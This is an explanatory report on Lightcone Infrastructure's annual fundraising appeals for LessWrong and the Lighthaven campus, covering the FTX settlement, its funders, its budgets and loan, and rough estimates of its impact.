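# Lightcone Infrastructure's annual fundraiser posts for LessWrong and Lighthaven

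## What the posts are and why Lightcone turned to its readers

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs two websites and a conference campus, mostly for people who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Oliver Habryka leads it, and its core team had seven people in late 2024. He asked readers to fund the coming year's work in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, published on 30 November 2024, and again in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, published on 13 December 2025. Many of those readers belong to the rationality community, a loose movement of people trying to reason more accurately, or to effective altruism, a related movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

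LessWrong, the older of the two websites, is a public forum for long essays and comments on reasoning and AI. Habryka's team relaunched it in 2017 after an earlier version had faded. He blames that decline on a lack of active software development. The AI Alignment Forum is a companion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Habryka says a newcomer in 2017 could hardly learn that field without talking to one of a few core researchers, and he wanted written explanations to replace those conversations. Lighthaven, the campus, covers about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone bought the property, then a hotel, for $16.5M, spent roughly $6M on renovations, and now rents it out for conferences and residential programmes.

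Lightcone developed within the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that served as its legal and financial home. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an earlier and smaller appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Habryka described moving much of the team into a new, separate charity. The connection to CFAR matters below because both organisations ended up in the same lawsuit.

### The form of the posts

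Habryka warned readers that the first post was "a marathon". The second is almost 15,000 words long by his count, and LessWrong lists its reading time as 63 minutes. Each opens with a short summary and a fundraising figure, about $3M in 2024 and about $2M in 2025. Each then covers, in order, Lightcone's projects, its finances and the state of its funders, some deliberately rough estimates of impact, plans for the next year, rewards for donors, and how to give.

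The two posts differ in emphasis. Much of the first is testimonials from AI researchers about particular LessWrong essays. In the second, Habryka moved a summary of the accounts close to the top and devoted much of the review to websites his team had built for other groups, among them AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how powerful AI might arrive. He also reprinted long passages of the 2024 post, with its rough estimates of impact, and collected what outsiders had written about donating to Lightcone, including one recommendation against it.

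Lightcone offers donors tangible rewards, some of them built into the campus. In 2024 Habryka offered a T-shirt for $1,000, a place on a public leaderboard for $5,000, and a bench or similar object with a plaque for $1,000. So many donors wanted benches that he doubled the price of a bench within days. A donor who goes by Drethelin opened the first fundraiser with $150,000, and Lightcone named its northwest gardens after him for at least two years. By 2025 Lightcone had added a $20,000 tier for a meeting room, gazebo or similar structure, and it reserved lecture halls for larger gifts.

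### The FTX money

The FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had given Lightcone the largest sums in earlier years. Lightcone lost their funding in different ways and to different degrees.

The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 amid evidence of large-scale fraud. FTX's collapse ended the grants and put those already paid at risk. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate sue to recover money the company gave away shortly before it failed, so that creditors can share it. A charity may have to repay a grant even if it has already spent the money on honest work.

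In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum during the dispute, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had received about $4M in FTX grants, all in 2022. By the time FTX collapsed, his team had spent or contractually committed nearly all of it, mostly on a shared office in Berkeley, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year. Habryka asked both remaining funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover existing debts.

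On 13 May 2024 the FTX estate sued Lightcone, CFAR and a related company, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, in the Delaware bankruptcy court (PacerMonitor docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). The estate wanted about $5M, which it said had helped to buy the hotel (Protos, *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*, 2024). Habryka disputed the figure, writing that about $1M of it was an escrow deposit that FTX had put up during the purchase and that Lightcone never owned. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and nobody at FTX was answering by the time the title company tried to return the deposit.

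He also wrote that Lightcone had already offered the estate about $700,000, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash reserves, and that the estate had rejected the offer without countering. He admitted leaving some of the estate's earlier messages unanswered, as every lawyer he interviewed had advised, and said he now thought that advice was something of a mistake. Some of the replies were unsympathetic. One commenter pointed out that the charity had at least got some charitable work out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing, and doubted that the law should shield recipients of such large and recent gifts.

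The parties settled for $1.7M between the summer of 2024 and the end of November. In the first post, Habryka describes this as around half of what FTX had given and says legal fees took another 15%. If FTX gave $4M, as he had said earlier, the settlement was about 43% of the grants, the fees were about $600,000, and Lightcone kept the benefit of perhaps $1.7M. Habryka also lost most of a year's working energy to the case.

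### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker that advises donors on where to give. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the first post, Good Ventures will no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributes this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation. He understands the rule to exclude nearly any organisation that does "rationality community building", even as a small part of its work, though he found the exact boundary unclear.

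Open Philanthropy's records suggest that it withdrew its support for Lightcone in stages. They list two grants totalling $2.96M over two years, a follow-up to support it gave in September 2022. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59M, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy was therefore already winding down its support for part of the organisation while Good Ventures still accepted its recommendations, so Good Ventures' later decision cannot explain that part of the loss. It is also uncertain whether the rest of the funding would have continued. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants, commented under the 2024 post that his team never decided whether to renew, and that he did not know what it would have decided. He did think LessWrong had been strongly positive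 for the field.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

That left SFF, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF distributes his money through the S-Process, which uses software that Lightcone helped write. In each round, a panel of evaluators called recommenders reads the applications. For every applicant, each recommender enters a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn enters similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. The software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and Tallinn makes final adjustments. SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes.

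This creates a conflict-of-interest problem for Lightcone. Habryka writes that about half of the recommenders have historically had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone, because SFF applies its rules strictly and tends to recruit from his team's friends. A recused recommender directs no money to Lightcone. The system rewards having one enthusiastic champion, and the recusal rule excludes the people most likely to be champions, as it is largely meant to.

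The published results show Lightcone depending on a small group of recommenders. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, and the six on the main track accounted for $1,245,000 of the $1,311,000 recommended for Lightcone. The three on the "fairness" track recommended nothing for it. The year before, Lightcone's total was $513,500 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $410,000, with CFAR as the receiving charity.

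The second difficulty comes from the FTX settlement. Lightcone did not have $1.7M, so Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided it. Habryka's 2024 post describes the money as an advance on donations that Tallinn would otherwise have made later, and the repayment works like this:

- SFF recommends a grant to Lightcone in the usual way.
- Tallinn expects to pay half of it and to withhold the other half.
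- The withheld halves accumulate until they reach $1.29M, after which Lightcone receives its grants in full.

If SFF recommended $1M, for example, Lightcone would get $500,000 and the balance would fall from $1.29M to $790,000. SFF would have to recommend $2.58M for Lightcone to clear the balance, which is more than it recommended for Lightcone in the three rounds above combined. Habryka attributes the difference between $1.7M and $1.29M to complicated settlement talks and to Tallinn's view that the lower figure was fairer. The terms are generous, because Lightcone repays only about three-quarters of what it received, and only out of future grants that SFF recommends.

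The deduction also means that the published figures of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) overstate what reaches Lightcone. The 2025 total includes a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as outside donors give. SFF lists the match at 25 cents per outside dollar, but Habryka told readers to expect 12.5 cents because of the deduction. The same SFF list names Lightcone as the receiving charity for four other projects, totaling about $1.2M, but that money does not pay for LessWrong or Lighthaven.

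### One sixth of the old funding

Habryka makes a rough estimate by assuming that the three funders each supplied a third of Lightcone's money in 2022. Two of them have gone, and Tallinn is withholding half of his third to recover the cost of the settlement, which leaves a sixth of the original funding.

He calls the sum extremely rough, and there are things wrong with it. The three shares were not exactly equal, the halving is temporary, and the withheld money is repayment for help that Lightcone had already received in full. Still, the grant figures do not make it look too gloomy. Habryka puts Lightcone's size before the cuts at $8M a year. A sixth of that is about $1.3M, which is roughly what SFF recommended in 2025 before any withholding and more than twice what it recommended in 2024. (Annual spending is not the same as grant income, so this is only a loose check.)

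Lightcone already relied on individual donors to help fill its funding gap before Habryka made the first public appeal to all of LessWrong's readers in 2024. In 2023, as Lightcone shrank to about $3M a year, the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb gave $1M each. The writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Together, the four gifts were about five times SFF's grant for the second half of that year.

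Habryka had also ruled out some institutional money to avoid conflicts of interest. He helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant programme within the effective altruism movement, so Lightcone had never applied to it or to its sister programme, the EA Infrastructure Fund. In 2023 Lightcone ran its own grant round, Lightspeed Grants, which recommended $9.62M according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as the largest donor. Habryka did not feel comfortable applying to that kind of programme either. These decisions left Lightcone handing out far more money than it was taking in.

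### What had changed by December 2025

Little had changed when Habryka wrote the second post. Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and as far as he could tell it still kept some kind of blacklist that ruled Lightcone out. SFF was still paying, with the same deduction, though he expected a successful fundraiser to bring the deduction close to its end.

The one new institutional source was the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gave Lightcone a grant in mid-2025 despite the conflict of interest that had previously kept Lightcone from applying. Habryka did not expect a second grant, because the Centre for Effective Altruism was absorbing the fund and he thought its new leadership would be much warier of being associated with Lightcone. Other AI safety programmes had appeared, including one at ARIA, a British government research agency, and several at AI companies. According to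 Habryka, these programmes pay for research directly and cannot fund the forums and buildings that researchers use.

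## Budgets, targets and what was raised

LessWrong and most of Lightcone's other projects earn very little, so donations cover nearly all their costs. Lighthaven earns millions of dollars a year from events and comes fairly close to covering its costs, but it also needs donations because it carries a $20M loan. One late interest payment on that loan accounts for most of the difference between the $3M Lightcone needed in its 2024 appeal and the $2M it needed a year later.

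### The loan and the owner

In the comments under *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka put the cost of renovating the $16.5M hotel at $7M to $8M. The usual figure is $6M, but his includes $1.2M for a separate building next door. Jaan Tallinn lent $20M, enough for the purchase and $3.5M of the renovation. Another $3M or so came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy.

The interest on Lightcone's $20M loan is $1M a year, or 5%. A June 2026 LessWrong post on Lighthaven's finances describes the loan as interest-only, so Lightcone's yearly payments do not reduce the amount it owes.

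Habryka's statements about who owns the campus seem to conflict. He writes of Lightcone buying the property and paying a mortgage on it, but he has also written that a company of Tallinn's owns all of the equity. According to the FTX estate's lawsuit, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC bought the hotel, and Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Tallinn, lent the $20M. Slimrock holds a deed of trust over the property, which works much like a mortgage, so Slimrock can take the campus if Lightcone stops paying. According to the June 2026 post, the owner is now Lighthaven LLC, which belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure.

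Lightcone therefore owns Lighthaven, and Tallinn's company is the lender. Habryka was probably speaking loosely about equity and meant that the debt is about as large as the property's value.

Habryka guessed in late 2024 that if Lightcone had to sell the campus, a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay $15M. He thought $20M was reasonable if the buyer could run it as a conference venue. At either price, Lightcone would have nothing left from the sale after repaying its debt to Tallinn. It would still have the building next door, which it owns outright and values at about $1M.

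Habryka also compared Lighthaven with the rented Berkeley office that preceded it. By late 2024 Lightcone had spent about $3M of donations on the renovation and lost about $1.5M running the campus, while the office would have cost about $2M over the same period. On those figures, Lighthaven had cost $2.5M more than keeping the office would have, assuming the campus is worth $20M. At the hotel price, the difference would be $7.5M.

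### Lighthaven's forecasts and results

Lightcone has repeatedly underestimated what Lighthaven costs to run. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, its early guess was about $500,000 a year. The table gives the later forecasts and the results for Lighthaven alone.

| Year and estimate | Running costs | Interest | Revenue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
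| 2024, forecast a year earlier | $0.8M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $0.8M |
| 2024, result | $1.6M | $1.0M | $1.8M | $0.8M |
| 2025, first forecast | $0.8M | $1.0M | $1.2M | $0.6M |
| 2025, forecast of November 2024 | $1.6M | $1.0M | $2.6M | none |
| 2025, result | about $2.6M | $1.0M | about $3.2M | about $0.4M |

The interest column shows what fell due for each year. Lightcone did not pay the 2024 interest until 2025.

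In 2024 revenue and running costs each came in $800,000 above the forecast, so the gap was exactly as large as Habryka had expected. The following year went less well. Revenue beat the latest forecast by about $600,000, but running costs exceeded it by about $1M, and the hoped-for break-even became a gap of $400,000. Habryka had expected costs to stay flat while revenue grew, because he saw a lot of waste to cut and thought some of the 2024 costs would not recur. A busier venue naturally costs more to run, but here the extra costs were larger than the extra revenue. (The comparison is a little rough, since Lightcone may not have drawn the line between Lighthaven and its other work in the same place each year.)

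About $300,000 of Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone applied for a charitable exemption in 2024 and expects a decision to take two to three years. If Lightcone gets the exemption, it will recover the tax it paid while waiting, and the 2025 gap will shrink to about $100,000.

The June 2026 post gives a somewhat more favorable account of the same year, with revenue of $3.25M and an operating profit of about $850,000 before interest. That implies a gap of only $150,000. The most likely explanation is that the post leaves out most or all of the property tax. That would be reasonable if Lightcone were sure of getting the refund, but it isn't.

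Lightcone's own events had little net effect on its finances. LessOnline, its annual conference for bloggers, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025. Inkhaven was a residency in which 41 writers each published a post every day in November. It charged $2,000 to $4,000 per resident, with financial help for about half of them, and raised about $75,000 from sponsors. Habryka estimates that Inkhaven still cost Lightcone about $50,000 overall, mainly because the team could have rented the campus to someone else that month.

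### Where the donations went in 2025

Lightcone spent about $3.1M of donations in 2025: $0.4M to cover Lighthaven's gap, $1.7M on LessWrong and the other projects, and $1M on overdue interest from 2024. Habryka says the total almost exactly matched the year's donations. Without the overdue interest, it would have been $2.1M, which is the basis for the $2M target for 2026.

On this split, $1.4M, or 45% of the donations, went to Lighthaven. That is close to what Lightcone had led donors to expect. During the first drive, one donor held back because he thought most of the money would go to the campus. Habryka replied that, apart from the late payment, Lighthaven was close to breaking even, and that most of the remaining cost came from LessWrong and the team's general work. His colleague kave then calculated that a little under half of the $3M would go to Lighthaven, counting the late $1M payment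 and about 35% of the core team's time, worth $0.49M. The donor doubled his gift after this exchange.

Staff are the main cost outside Lighthaven. The 2025 budget had $1.4M for the core team, including payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space. Habryka guessed that about 65% of the team's work would go into LessWrong, and he put the site's labour cost at about $800,000 for the equivalent of four people. Most of the site's budget pays people to write software and moderate, while the servers cost about $120,000.

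In 2025 Lightcone also received about $1M for outside projects that use its charitable status, mostly without charging them a fee.

### The first drive

Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when Habryka published the 2024 appeal. The interest due in early November had moved to March 2025, so two payments would fall within one year. He set a milestone for each million dollars:

- With $1M, Lightcone could make the late payment in March and keep going until May.
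- With $2M, it could keep going until the next payment fell due in November.
- With $3M, it could make that payment too and reach the end of the year.

Lightcone had little room to cut spending if it fell short of these milestones. Interest made up $2M of the $3M, and Habryka wrote that missing a payment would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy. He thought that even dismissing a third of the core team and every specialist software engineer would cut spending by at most 20%.

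The drive closed in January 2025 with just over $2.1M, about 70% of the target. Roughly 600 people gave, so the average gift was about $3,500, though a few large gifts raised that average. The opening gift of $150,000 was 7% of the total. Some donors gave private-company shares, which Lightcone still had not sold in December 2025.

That left a shortfall of about $900,000, nearly as much as the late interest payment. Habryka's fallback was to borrow against the building next door, but commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits and offered poor rates. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund provided more money in mid-2025, and Lightcone made the payment without borrowing. The public appeal raised about two-thirds of what Lightcone spent from donations that year, and Lightcone still needed institutional funders for much of the rest.

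(A footnote by Lightcone Infrastructure dates the deferral from 2023 to 2024. That must be a slip, since the main text of the same post and the 2024 appeal both have the payment moving from 2024 to 2025.)

### The thresholds for 2026

By December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank. Habryka described what would happen at different levels of funding.

If Lightcone raised less than $1.4M, he expected to close it and begin selling Lighthaven, unless donors firmly committed to giving more before the money ran out. He promised to find somewhere suitable for LessWrong's existing content, but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget for long.

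At $1.4M Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the building next door. He expected the mortgage to cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost Lighthaven income, because the lender would restrict how Lightcone used the building. In the comments he added that Lightcone would still have to make major cuts at this level, so he did not mark it on the fundraiser's progress bar, which had a stop at each million dollars. One reader had mistaken the $1M stop for the survival threshold and urged him to move it.

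With $2M, Lightcone would carry on as before, with at least one additional major project and one or two new hires. Habryka aimed for $3M partly to keep enough in reserve that Lightcone would not run out of money again in exactly twelve months. He also wanted to build AI tools for LessWrong, pay contractors, and do more public communication about AI risk. When asked how much he preferred money now to money later, he gave a discount rate of 15% to 20% a year, meaning that $100 today was worth about as much to Lightcone as $115 to $120 in a year.

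### The SFF match

After Tallinn's deduction, SFF's match added 12.5% to the first $2.6M donated in the second drive, for a maximum of $325,000. For each $1,000 matched, Lightcone received another $125, and a further $125 went towards the money it owes Tallinn from the FTX settlement.

The progress bar included the matching money, so donors had to give about $1.78M for it to reach $2M, and $2.675M for it to reach $3M.

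### What the second drive raised

Lightcone does not appear to have published a final total for the second drive. The best public figure is from June 2026, when Lightcone's page on the donation site Every.org, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2M goal.

The real total is probably higher. Every.org was the main route for donors in the United States, but Habryka invited people with large gifts of cryptocurrency or unusual assets to contact him directly, and British donors had to use other charities. Matching would also add about $180,000 to the Every.org figure alone.

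Lightcone's Manifund page showed about $237,000. The page is older than the second drive, and at least one donor had already used it by the time of the first. Its total therefore includes money from different years, and adding it to the Every.org figure would be a mistake.

It seems safe to conclude that Lightcone raised more than the $1.4M it needed to survive. Donations through Every.org alone exceeded that amount, and Lightcone was still operating and starting new projects in the summer of 2026. It is much less clear whether it reached $2M, and there is no good evidence that it reached $3M.

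### Losing MATS

Lighthaven's largest known customer was leaving just as the second drive began. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2M, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue. It was moving to its own space for its summer programme. (Habryka's footnote gives the year as 2025, but he must mean 2026.)

He nevertheless forecast that Lighthaven's revenue would rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. That looks ambitious, because if all of the MATS money disappeared, Lightcone would need $1.3M to $1.4M of new business to meet the forecast, and its other customers had brought in only about $2M in 2025. Habryka argued that losing MATS should raise revenue in the long run, since it paid less per day than almost any other customer. But he did not expect Lightcone to complete the shift to higher-paying customers within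 2026.

Meanwhile, the campus had a lot of empty summer dates. Habryka told readers that bringing in a $100,000 booking could be as useful as donating $70,000, because hosting an event on an otherwise empty date costs relatively little. He thought a $40,000 booking for a small event might be worth a $15,000 donation.

The June 2026 post projects $3.5M in revenue for the year. Its author thought this would cover the interest in full, but warned that autumn bookings were sparse. Even $3.5M would leave a gap of about $100,000 if running costs stayed at the 2025 level and Lightcone had to keep paying property tax.

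### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing grants that could also become a substantial source of income. It builds on SFF's S-Process and, like it, lets funders defer to evaluators they trust. Funders can also choose projects directly.

When several funders want to support the same project, the software divides the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody has to commit money until the end of the round, when every funder must approve the final allocation.

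Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15M to $25M, which would bring the platform $450,000 to $750,000 at the full rate. He hoped to run a similar round every three months, which would bring in $1.8M to $3M a year, about as much as Lightcone has been asking its readers for.

But Lightcone could not spend all of that on LessWrong. The fee also has to pay for screening applications, checking recipients and sending out the money, and large funders get a discount. The first recommendations were not due until about 22 October 2026, and funders then had two months to pay, so the platform could add little to Lightcone's budget in 2026.

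Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the largest expected funders. Moskovitz's foundation no longer accepts recommendations to fund Lightcone, but some of his money would still reach it, as payment for a service rather than support for LessWrong. Lightcone would also collect fees from the Long-Term Future Fund, which its leader, Habryka, helps manage, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which became a Lightcone programme in 2025. Each fund planned to contribute about $2M.

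Habryka had also considered how much Lightcone should rely on money from AI company employees. He expected staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start giving away very large sums, but said he would not want AI companies and their current employees to supply more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding. He feared that these donors would tend to share the same views and could pressure Lightcone by withdrawing together. He was willing to exempt safety researchers at Google DeepMind from that limit because he considered them more independent.

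Habryka had not published a third appeal in the series by 6 December 2026, but it may just have been too early, since he published the second on 13 December. He had also posted a much shorter request, *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, in June 2023, more than a year before the first long appeal.

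## How the posts estimate Lightcone's impact

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, published in 2024, Habryka wrote that he thought no organisation had done more per dollar than Lightcone over the previous five years to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He expected this to stay true for the next five. He added that he could not be very confident in such a big claim, but that the evidence seemed to lean that way. A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure still called itself probably the best option for donors, while conceding that it is exceptionally hard to know whether anyone is changing the long-run future for the better.

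Habryka also thinks the harm done by the wider community around Lightcone may be about as large as the good, and he is unsure which is larger. This caveat matters more for the estimates than the previous one, because nearly all of them measure the amount of influence, through readers, survey mentions, reading time or revenue. If that influence is harmful on balance, a higher estimate means more harm. He introduced the calculations as "terrible quantitative estimates" that would miss 95% of the complexity.

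### Traffic and influential readers

By 2024, activity on LessWrong was four to five times its 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. Users had added about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments since the relaunch, though Habryka did not try to estimate how much of this they would have written elsewhere. Many measures of activity peaked in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and some widely read essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder.

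In 2025 Google Analytics showed almost twice as many users as before and about 65% more visits and page views. AI agents now inflate such counts, and Habryka thinks the tool overstated the increase about twofold. That would mean users rose by roughly 50% and visits and page views by about a third. He suggested multiplying the previous year's estimates for LessWrong by about 1.5. This is reasonable for users but generous for page views, which he put at about 20 million in 2024 and 22 million in 2025. Applying the multiplier to the survey results below makes no sense, because they describe earlier years.

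A commenter, Czynski, objected that the posts treat volume as good in itself, when LessWrong may just have drawn writers and discussion away from independent blogs. Another commenter tested this on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, since he also posts his essays to LessWrong. The blog received 284 comments in three months of 2017, before the relaunch, and 259 in two months of 2020, while the LessWrong copies attracted even more discussion. This counts against Czynski's theory, though the comparison covers only one blog.

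Habryka expects most of LessWrong's impact to come from a few important people learning something at the right time. His main evidence is that the site's ideas have clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of five big AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted on LessWrong in its early days and credits Yudkowsky for his work on artificial general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that drew on ideas from LessWrong, strongly influenced Elon Musk. Many of Anthropic's leaders read the site or write on it. Habryka gives no example from Meta.

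Much of this happened before Habryka's team took over in 2017, so the credit belongs largely to the earlier LessWrong and to other organisations. It is also odd evidence of a benefit, because Habryka expects the decision to build superhuman AI to turn out badly and says LessWrong helped inspire some of the people building it.

He concedes that LessWrong's readership does not show that the site improves people's decisions. As a rough test, he asks whether LessWrong was early to discuss subjects that later proved important, and lists AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, COVID and prediction markets. In 2025 he listed its worst judgments too, including the view that neural networks were unpromising. That is an awkward mistake for a forum about AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the early interest in deep learning that he counts as a success.

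The evidence on research is better. Habryka estimates that learning the basics of AI alignment from public writing took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Habryka also cites praise from other researchers for more than a dozen essays. He chose the testimonials, so they show that the site helped some researchers but not how often it did.

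### Open Philanthropy's surveys

Open Philanthropy ran two surveys that come closer to measuring impact. It invited people it considered to be doing promising work on preventing global catastrophes and asked what had helped them enter the field or become more effective. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each respondent's work to be, and compared the resulting points with what each organisation had spent:

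| Organisation | Cost per impact point, 2020 |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented students, is run mostly by volunteers, and the figure doesn't count their time. LessWrong cost about half as much per point as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. This is probably the best number in either post, because a funder calculated it for its own use. The list is incomplete, because Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easy their budgets were to find, and Habryka removed one that had ranked below LessWrong because it asked him to.

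For 2023, Open Philanthropy shared only how often respondents mentioned each item, so Habryka divided the mentions by his own estimates of spending. He did not state the exact period he used, and working backwards from his results gives slightly different periods for different rows, perhaps because he rounded the budgets. The last column below uses 3.25 years for every row, which roughly matches his description of the survey as covering 2020 to early 2023.

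| Project | Mentions | Yearly budget | Mentions per $1M (Habryka) | Years implied | Mentions per $1M over 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |

Using the same period for everyone increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6% to 15%. Even 15% is small for inputs this rough, and the lead would vanish if Lightcone had actually spent about $2.65M a year. Lightcone's 55 mentions may also count some respondents twice, because they combine 40 for LessWrong with 15 for its other work, and respondents could name several items. If all 15 had also named LessWrong, Lightcone would score 5.4, about level with the university groups. On the other hand, Habryka left out 45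 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing because he could not put a budget on it.

Habryka called the division "an abuse of numbers." He concluded that Lightcone was competitive with the best options, but that the case for ranking it first was unstable. That seems right for LessWrong. The calculation is of little use for judging Lighthaven, since it leaves out the cost of building the campus and covers a period before most of its events.

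### Eli Rose's assessment

The most useful outside check is a comment by Open Philanthropy grantmaker Eli Rose, which Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted in 2025. Rose praised LessWrong's past effect on AI safety and thought the site and the AI Alignment Forum would probably keep bringing people and knowledge into the field in the medium term. He considered it reasonable for readers who shared Lightcone's goals to rank Lightcone among their best donation opportunities. His praise is more credible because he felt no personal debt to the site and was less drawn to its culture than many donors were.

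Rose thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong had affected many careers. He broadly accepted Habryka's method, though he stressed that it was rough, and he thought enough people had responded. He wrote that common sense also supported this conclusion, because LessWrong is the main public place online for detailed discussion of AI safety research.

Rose's main reservation was that the method does not really account for harm. Open Philanthropy asked about negative effects, but it had invited people already doing work it valued, so the sample was unlikely to include someone whom LessWrong had put off the field or led into bad work. He also thought a reader could reasonably believe that the same discussions would go better on another platform.

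Rose then considered how much good an additional dollar would do. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so extra spending on staff may add little. He guessed that Lightcone's returns diminish more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, which he called a very made-up number. He was sceptical of some of Habryka's plans for new projects. But he also noted that the team was stretched and had taken large pay cuts, and that careful interface design can improve online discussion. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, but said any assessment of Lighthaven should count its revenue as well as its costs.

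Rose's factor does not translate directly into a discount on the survey figures. But if the ratio of the next dollar's impact to the average dollar's were 3 to 10 times lower at Lightcone than at the other organisations, Lightcone's 7.4 would be equivalent to between 0.7 and 2.5, which would put it last in the table.

Habryka answered that LessWrong would probably die within three or four years if development slowed down a lot, as the old site had. A gift that helps Lightcone reach the $1.4M it needed to survive helps preserve everything it does, so average value is a fair guide to its impact. Rose's concern applies mainly to money beyond that amount.

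### Lighthaven's surplus

Habryka estimated Lighthaven's value from how he priced events. He asked organisers for the most they would pay before preferring their next-best venue, estimated what the event would cost Lightcone, and charged the midpoint. On average, the organisers' maximum was twice the cost. At that ratio, an event that cost Lightcone $100,000 was worth $200,000 to its organiser, who paid $150,000. Lightcone and the organiser each gained $50,000, and the event's value was 1.33 times the revenue.

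He applied this ratio to all of Lighthaven's events. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* he expected $2.8M of revenue over the next twelve months, which implied that the campus was worth funding if it cost less than about $3.7M. For 2025 he used revenue of $3.1M and got a limit of $4.12M, above the actual cost of $3.6M. The campus fails the same test for 2024, when revenue of $1.8M implied a limit of $2.4M and the campus cost $2.6M.

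Habryka also suggested that past donations to Lighthaven had done at least 1.33 times as much good as average donations to the organisations that use it. This doesn't follow, because 1.33 is the value per dollar of revenue and not per dollar donated. Donors pay for the gap between revenue and costs, and what organisers gain is the value they receive minus the price they pay. In 2024 donors had to cover $0.8M and organisers gained about $0.6M, or 75 cents per donated dollar. In 2025 the gap was $0.4M and the gain about $1.1M, or more than $2.50 per donated dollar. (Neither figure includes donations for the renovation.)

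The ratio may also be out of date. Habryka said in late 2024 that Lightcone had moved towards ordinary negotiation and planned to raise prices, but he was not sure it was getting a larger share of the surplus. If Lightcone captured three-quarters of the surplus instead of half, value would be 1.14 times revenue, or about $3.7M for 2025, barely more than the campus cost.

The organisers' answers could be too low or too high. Each extra dollar they said they would pay raised their price by 50 cents, so they had a reason to understate the amount. Many also raised their estimates after the event. But they were organisations with existing ties to Lightcone, often spending donated money, and other customers may value the campus less.

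These estimates measure what a venue is worth to an organiser, not what the event is worth to the world. Habryka says the calculation assumes that donors already think the organisations using Lighthaven deserve funding. A donor who thinks those organisations' work is worth half what they spend on it should halve the estimate. Habryka also charges more for events he considers harmful, and the formula would count that extra charge as extra benefit.

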